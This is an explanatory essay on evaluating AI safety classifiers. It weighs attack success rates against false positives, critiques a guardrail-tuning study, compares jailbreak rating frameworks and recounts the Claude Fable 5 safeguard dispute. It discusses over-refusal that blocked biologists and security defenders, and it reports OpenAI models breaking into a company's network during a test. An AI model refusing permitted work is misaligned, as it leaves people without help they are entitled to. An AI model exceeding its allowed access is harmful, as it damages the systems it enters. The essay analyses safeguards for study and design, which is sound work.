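A classifier with an adjustable threshold has a different pair of error rates at every setting. On a graph with FPR on the horizontal axis and ASR on the vertical, these pairs form a curve that usually falls steeply at first and then flattens. Moving further along the flat part blocks more benign users but stops almost no additional attacks.

Here are four invented systems:

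| System | ASR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 1% |
| Y | 5% | 0.05% |
| Z | 6% | 0.3% |
| W | 4% | 0.6% |

Y dominates Z, because it is better on both measures. Nobody should choose Z, however much or little they worry about attacks. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, and they could even be the same classifier at two thresholds. W is a less obvious failure. Neither X nor Y beats it on both measures, but a developer who sent a random 58% of conversations to X and the rest to Y would get the same FPR of 0.6% with an ASR of only 3.3%. (This works for single attempts. An attacker who can retry will soon be sent to Y.)

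Dominance in real data is often less clear than it looks. In Luo and Han's tests on GPT-5.4-mini, their largest system appeared to dominate the input and output pairs, but its FPR was lower by only one prompt. It had also added about two seconds to each answer in earlier tests, so it dominates only if delay does not matter.

Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for national security risks, pairs every adversarial prompt with a benign one and reports a risk score beside an over-refusal score. However, its leaderboard ranks models by risk score and puts the over-refusal score in parentheses. This ranking treats missed attacks as more important than blocked users, because a slightly safer model places higher even if it refuses far more benign requests.

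### The price of preventing one success

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are attacks. X lets 2 attacks succeed and blocks about 10,000 benign conversations, while Y lets 5 succeed and blocks about 500. Choosing X over Y therefore stops three more attacks but blocks about 9,500 more benign conversations, or roughly 3,170 for each additional attack stopped. X is better only if one successful attack does more harm than blocking that many benign conversations.

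To write this generally, let a be the share of conversations that are attacks, and let V be the harm of one success, measured in blocked benign conversations. The expected cost per conversation is

cost = a × ASR × V + (1 − a) × FPR

and X costs less than Y when

V > (1 − a) × (FPR of X − FPR of Y) / [a × (ASR of Y − ASR of X)]

If a blocked conversation wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, X is worth using if preventing a successful attack is worth more than about $3,170. This break-even figure rises to about $31,700 if the base rate falls from 100 to 10 attacks per million conversations. It is also only as reliable as the ASRs. If they came from tests of 100 goals each, the difference between 2 and 5 successes could easily be due to chance, and X might prevent no additional successes.

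A single combined score makes the same trade-off but hides it. The average of ASR and FPR is 1.5% for X and about 2.5% for Y, so X scores better. This average gives a percentage point of ASR the same weight as a percentage point of FPR. In this traffic, a point of ASR is one successful attack and a point of FPR is about 10,000 blocked conversations, so using the average in effect sets V at 10,000. If attacks made up 1% of traffic, it would set V at 99, though few people who average the two rates intend either value.

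### A study that tuned guardrails to one score

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, handed the choice of guardrails to an optimiser, which needs a single number to minimise. The study put guardrails around Mistral 7B, a small open model. Four safety instructions could each be on or off, two about jailbreaks in general and two about malware. A classifier read the prompt and the response, and replaced the response with a refusal if its harm score was too high. There were three filter settings: none, "mild", which blocked at a score of 0.5, and "strict", which blocked only at 0.8. (The setting called strict therefore blocks less.) That makes 48 configurations, which Abdulkadir tested on 50 malware prompts, 50 well-known jailbreaks and 50 benign prompts. The score to minimise was

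0.4 × malware ASR + 0.4 × jailbreak ASR + 0.1 × benign harm rate + 0.1 × delay

with each term normalised. Abdulkadir chose the weights by hand and acknowledges that they suit no particular product.

The study's full table of results makes it possible to try other weights. Leaving out delay, the winner depends on how heavily the benign measure counts relative to each of the attack measures. All three winners use the mild filter:

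| Relative weight of benign measure | Winning instructions | Malware ASR | Jailbreak ASR | Benign harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Both on jailbreaks | 38% | 90% | 30% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 (the study used 0.25) | One on jailbreaks, one on malware | 40% | 90% | 20% |
| Above 0.5 | Both on jailbreaks, one on malware | 42% | 90% | 16% |

The study's weight is close to the point where the winner changes. The malware ASR differs by one prompt out of 50 from one row to the next, so a rerun could easily produce different winners at the same weights.

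A bigger problem is that the benign measure is the share of benign prompts whose final response the classifier flags as harmful, not the share that the filter blocks, which would be an FPR. It was 42% even with no guardrails, when the filter could not have blocked anyone. Replacing a flagged answer with a refusal tends to lower the measure, so an optimiser that minimises it is rewarded for blocking benign users.

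The same classifier also judged the attacks, which Abdulkadir lists as a limitation. This overlap may explain why the jailbreak ASR stayed near 90%. If the judge used the usual cut-off of 0.5, the mild filter had already replaced every response that the judge would have counted as harmful. The remaining "successes" would then be refusals that the classifier flagged because its input also included the prompt. The high rate could therefore be a judging error rather than a sign that the guardrails were too weak, as Abdulkadir interprets it.

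The optimiser found good scores quickly. It tried 24 configurations on 10 prompts of each kind, then retested the best five in full. Abdulkadir describes this as roughly a tenth of the evaluations in the exhaustive search, but with the retests included it is about a fifth (1,470 responses against 7,200). That reduction is still useful, provided the score measures the right things. For real products, Abdulkadir recommends keeping the objectives separate or setting limits on some of them. A developer might minimise ASR subject to an FPR of at most 0.1%. The limit is still a value judgement, but users can see and object to it.

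### Retries and bans

The comparison of X and Y assumed one attempt per attacker. If 100 attackers can each try 50 times, and every attempt has the same independent chance of success, about 64% succeed against X and 92% against Y. The next table holds the benign traffic constant and varies the number of attempts:

| Attempts per attacker | Successes against X | Successes against Y | Extra benign blocks per success prevented |
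|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3,170 |
| 10 | 18 | 40 | 440 |
| 50 | 64 | 92 | 330 |
| 200 | 98 | 100 | 5,400 |

If attackers retry a moderate number of times, X's trade-off between missed attacks and blocked users is much better than it first seemed. With 200 retries, almost every attacker gets past both systems, and X's stricter blocking adds very little protection. If the successes instead came from a few goals that always succeed, the attempts would not be independent and the break-even would stay at 3,170.

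When attackers can keep trying, the effort needed for a success may be more informative than the ASR. An attacker needs 50 attempts on average against X and 20 against Y, so a success against X takes 2.5 times as many attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measures this effort in dollars. Developing an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5, compared with an estimate of more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A cost of a few thousand dollars would deter a casual attacker but not a government.

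A low FPR also makes it practical to ban accounts, which limits retries. Suppose the service closes an account after three blocked conversations, and every failed attack is blocked. An attacker with one account gets at most three attempts, and succeeds 6% of the time against X and 14% against Y. But if innocent users have ten conversations a month and errors are independent, X would ban about 12% of them within a year, compared with about one in 30,000 for Y. A 12% rate is probably too high for any company to accept, so the realistic choice may be between Y with bans, where 14 of the 100 attackers succeed, and X without them, where 64 succeed after 50 attempts. Y would then stop more attackers and block fewer innocent users. Its advantage shrinks if attackers can cheaply open new accounts, so an evaluator should include the cost of a new account in the threat model.

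### Adding severity

So far every success has counted the same. To include severity, an evaluator divides the attacks into types, each with its own share of traffic, ASR and harm:

cost = [sum over types k of a(k) × ASR(k) × V(k)] + (1 − a) × FPR

Suppose 90 of the 100 attacks seek something minor and 10 seek something severe, and that preventing a success is worth 50 blocked conversations if it is minor and 100,000 if it is severe. With one attempt per attacker, and if X's lower ASR applies equally to both types, X prevents 2.7 minor successes and 0.3 severe ones. That is worth about 30,100 blocked conversations, well above the 9,500 extra conversations that X blocks. If the three extra successes that X prevents are all minor, preventing them is worth only 150. The overall ASR is the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs a separate ASR for each type of harm.

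The values of V are harder to agree on than the rates. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for grading jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it, the framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

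| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Close to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

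Capability gain and scope measure how serious the jailbreak is, and the two ease scores measure how likely it is to be used. The framework combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how low or high the rating can be, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new cannot be rated high just because it is easy to use. A zero means that ordinary security procedures should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless.

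The framework is still a draft. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test Version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

The draft closely resembles one that Anthropic published in July. In Anthropic's version, scoring stops if capability gain is zero, and the final level can be higher than the calculated one but never lower. Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month would have been severe, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. V therefore falls as freely available tools improve, and a strict threshold that was justified at launch may not be a year later. A developer's rating can also fall because a competitor released a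 capable model with weak safeguards.

Other scoring systems make quite different judgements. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, calculates

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

where the terms are the shares of vendors, models and subjects on which the jailbreak works, and the quality of the answers. One example scores 6.95 out of 10. None of the terms asks whether an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, so a jailbreak could score near 10 here and zero for capability gain. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, prefers to keep its four measures apart: how many requests a jailbreak works on, whether it survives long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can reproduce it.

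None of these ratings can directly replace V in the cost formula, because a score of 3 is not three times as bad as a score of 1. Anthropic intends each step of its own scale to be several times more serious than the last. Adding up ratings would give far too little weight to the worst jailbreaks.

### Who bears a high false positive rate

A strict threshold is easiest to justify in a narrow field where one successful attack could be catastrophic. V is very large there, and because few conversations touch the field, even a high error rate within it blocks a small share of all conversations. Suppose 20,000 of the million conversations are about biology, and a classifier wrongly blocks half of them. The overall FPR is about 1%, the same as X's, but all the wrongly blocked conversations are about biology, so biologists find the service nearly unusable.

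Anthropic said it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Its tests had shown that the model could give a malicious user significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. The block mostly hindered scientists and clinicians, whose work is difficult to separate from weapons research. For example, researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

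The expected-cost formula adds up blocked conversations regardless of who had them, so 10,000 people blocked once count the same as 100 people blocked 100 times. An evaluator who thinks repeated blocking is worse can set a limit for each group, such as an FPR of at most 5% for microbiologists, in addition to the overall limit. The blocked work may also have protected other people. Blocking a conversation in which a hospital's security team is fixing a flaw does more harm than wasting the team's time, so a single cost for all blocked conversations understates the harm of refusing defenders.

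### The case of Claude Fable 5

Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. According to CSO, the company said that under 5% of sessions had a request fall back to a weaker model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that his routine incident response and forensic work had triggered the fallback. Both accounts could be right. If security staff accounted for 5% of all sessions, nearly every one of their sessions could trigger the fallback and the overall rate could still be under 5%.

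Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers of a way to bypass the safeguards. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

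Officials presented the order as a last resort. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes Sacks as saying that the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw.

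In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complains that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. But the two sides had at least discussed the bypass. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model, cites reports that Amodei argued in several earlier calls that it was narrow. After reviewing the evidence, Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. Much weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the only attack demonstrated in Amazon's report.

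Many security researchers sided with the company on the order but disliked its safeguards. In an open letter quoted by Defense One (2026), they described the protections as so aggressive that they were a "source of humor" on launch day. They asked for transparent enforcement and time to fix problems. They also pointed out that several other models, including Chinese ones, have the same capability, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who had read the Amazon paper, argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work and that any attempt to fix it "would only weaken the model for defense".

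The government lifted the controls on 30 June. DW reports that the Commerce Secretary's letter cited Anthropic's commitments, including one to detect and address security problems proactively. The model returned the next day with the new classifier, which interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that this was exactly the harm she had predicted. She argued that it would do the most harm to organisations that need the help most, because most of them will never qualify for Mythos 5.

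If Anthropic and the researchers are right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, preventing it has almost no value, and the attacks stopped could not justify any increase in false positives. Anthropic's own draft framework would give such a bypass its lowest rating, although the company wrote that draft after the dispute. The government has not published evidence that the bypass was more serious. But the new classifier also helped to end 18 days in which nobody could use the model, which is equivalent to a 100% FPR and far worse than some extra interruptions. The expected-cost formula leaves out regulatory pressure. A developer that expects a regulator to react to any publicised jailbreak, however minor, will set its thresholds more strictly than the harm to the public would justify.

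Five US senators made a similar argument in August. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that an opaque process may lead American developers to overcorrect. It cites a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in because American models refused too much of the work. OpenAI models had broken into the company's network during an internal test that went wrong. This is one incident, but it is consistent with the refusals that Campbell and colleagues found in the cyber-defence competition. The senators also asked how officials would distinguish isolated jailbreaks from unacceptable risks, a question the Forum's draft is meant to help answer.

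Anthropic has since relaxed the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Without attack success rates from before and after the change, that figure does not show whether Anthropic built a better classifier or set the existing one to block less, which would let more attacks through.

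### Alternatives to blocking

A flag can lead to a refusal, a second check or human review. Human review after the answer has been sent suits harms that build up over many conversations, such as a fraud campaign, because staff can still close the account. It is a poor defence when a single answer would be disastrous.

Falling back to a weaker model does less harm to benign users than refusing them. If a false positive that triggers a fallback is a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, the break-even between X and Y drops from 3,170 to about 630 refusals per success prevented. But the weaker model may also help the attacker. If its answer does a fifth as much harm as the stronger model's, each catch prevents only four fifths of the harm, and the break-even rises to about 790. An evaluator therefore has to run the attacks against the fallback model as well.

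Users should also know when a fallback has happened. At launch, Anthropic made some of Fable 5's other safeguards invisible, because visible ones can be probed and take longer to make robust. Invisible ones could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic has since apologised, calling this the wrong trade-off and promising a visible fallback (Willison, 2026). A user who gets a worse answer without knowing why cannot rephrase the question, appeal or switch to another tool, and the error never appears in complaints.

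A model can give a partial answer that helps the user but withholds the most dangerous part. Anthropic intends Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can also find, but not to generate exploits for them automatically. Defenders can still do much of their work under this limit, but testers often need a working exploit to prove that a flaw matters. Jordan found that models almost always explained topics on which they had refused to supply something usable, which suggests that they already draw a similar line. The evaluator still has to check whether an attacker can assemble the missing part from several partial answers.

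Verified access deals with the uneven burden most directly, because it lets professionals prove who they are and then use a less restricted system. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Mythos 5 was available in its security product and that it would expand its Cyber Verification Program. It also runs a programme for life scientists with more permissive biology safeguards. If verification moved half of X's 10,000 wrongly blocked conversations to such a system, X would block 1,500 more conversations than Y for each additional success prevented, down from 3,170.

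That calculation leaves out attacks through verified accounts, whether by people using stolen passwords or by professionals with bad intentions. The permissive system will stop fewer of these attacks, so evaluators should measure its ASR separately, using an attacker who has already passed the identity check. They should also count the people who applied for access and were turned away. A student, a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may have a good reason to ask but no employer or certificate to prove it, and they remain subject to the public system's FPR.
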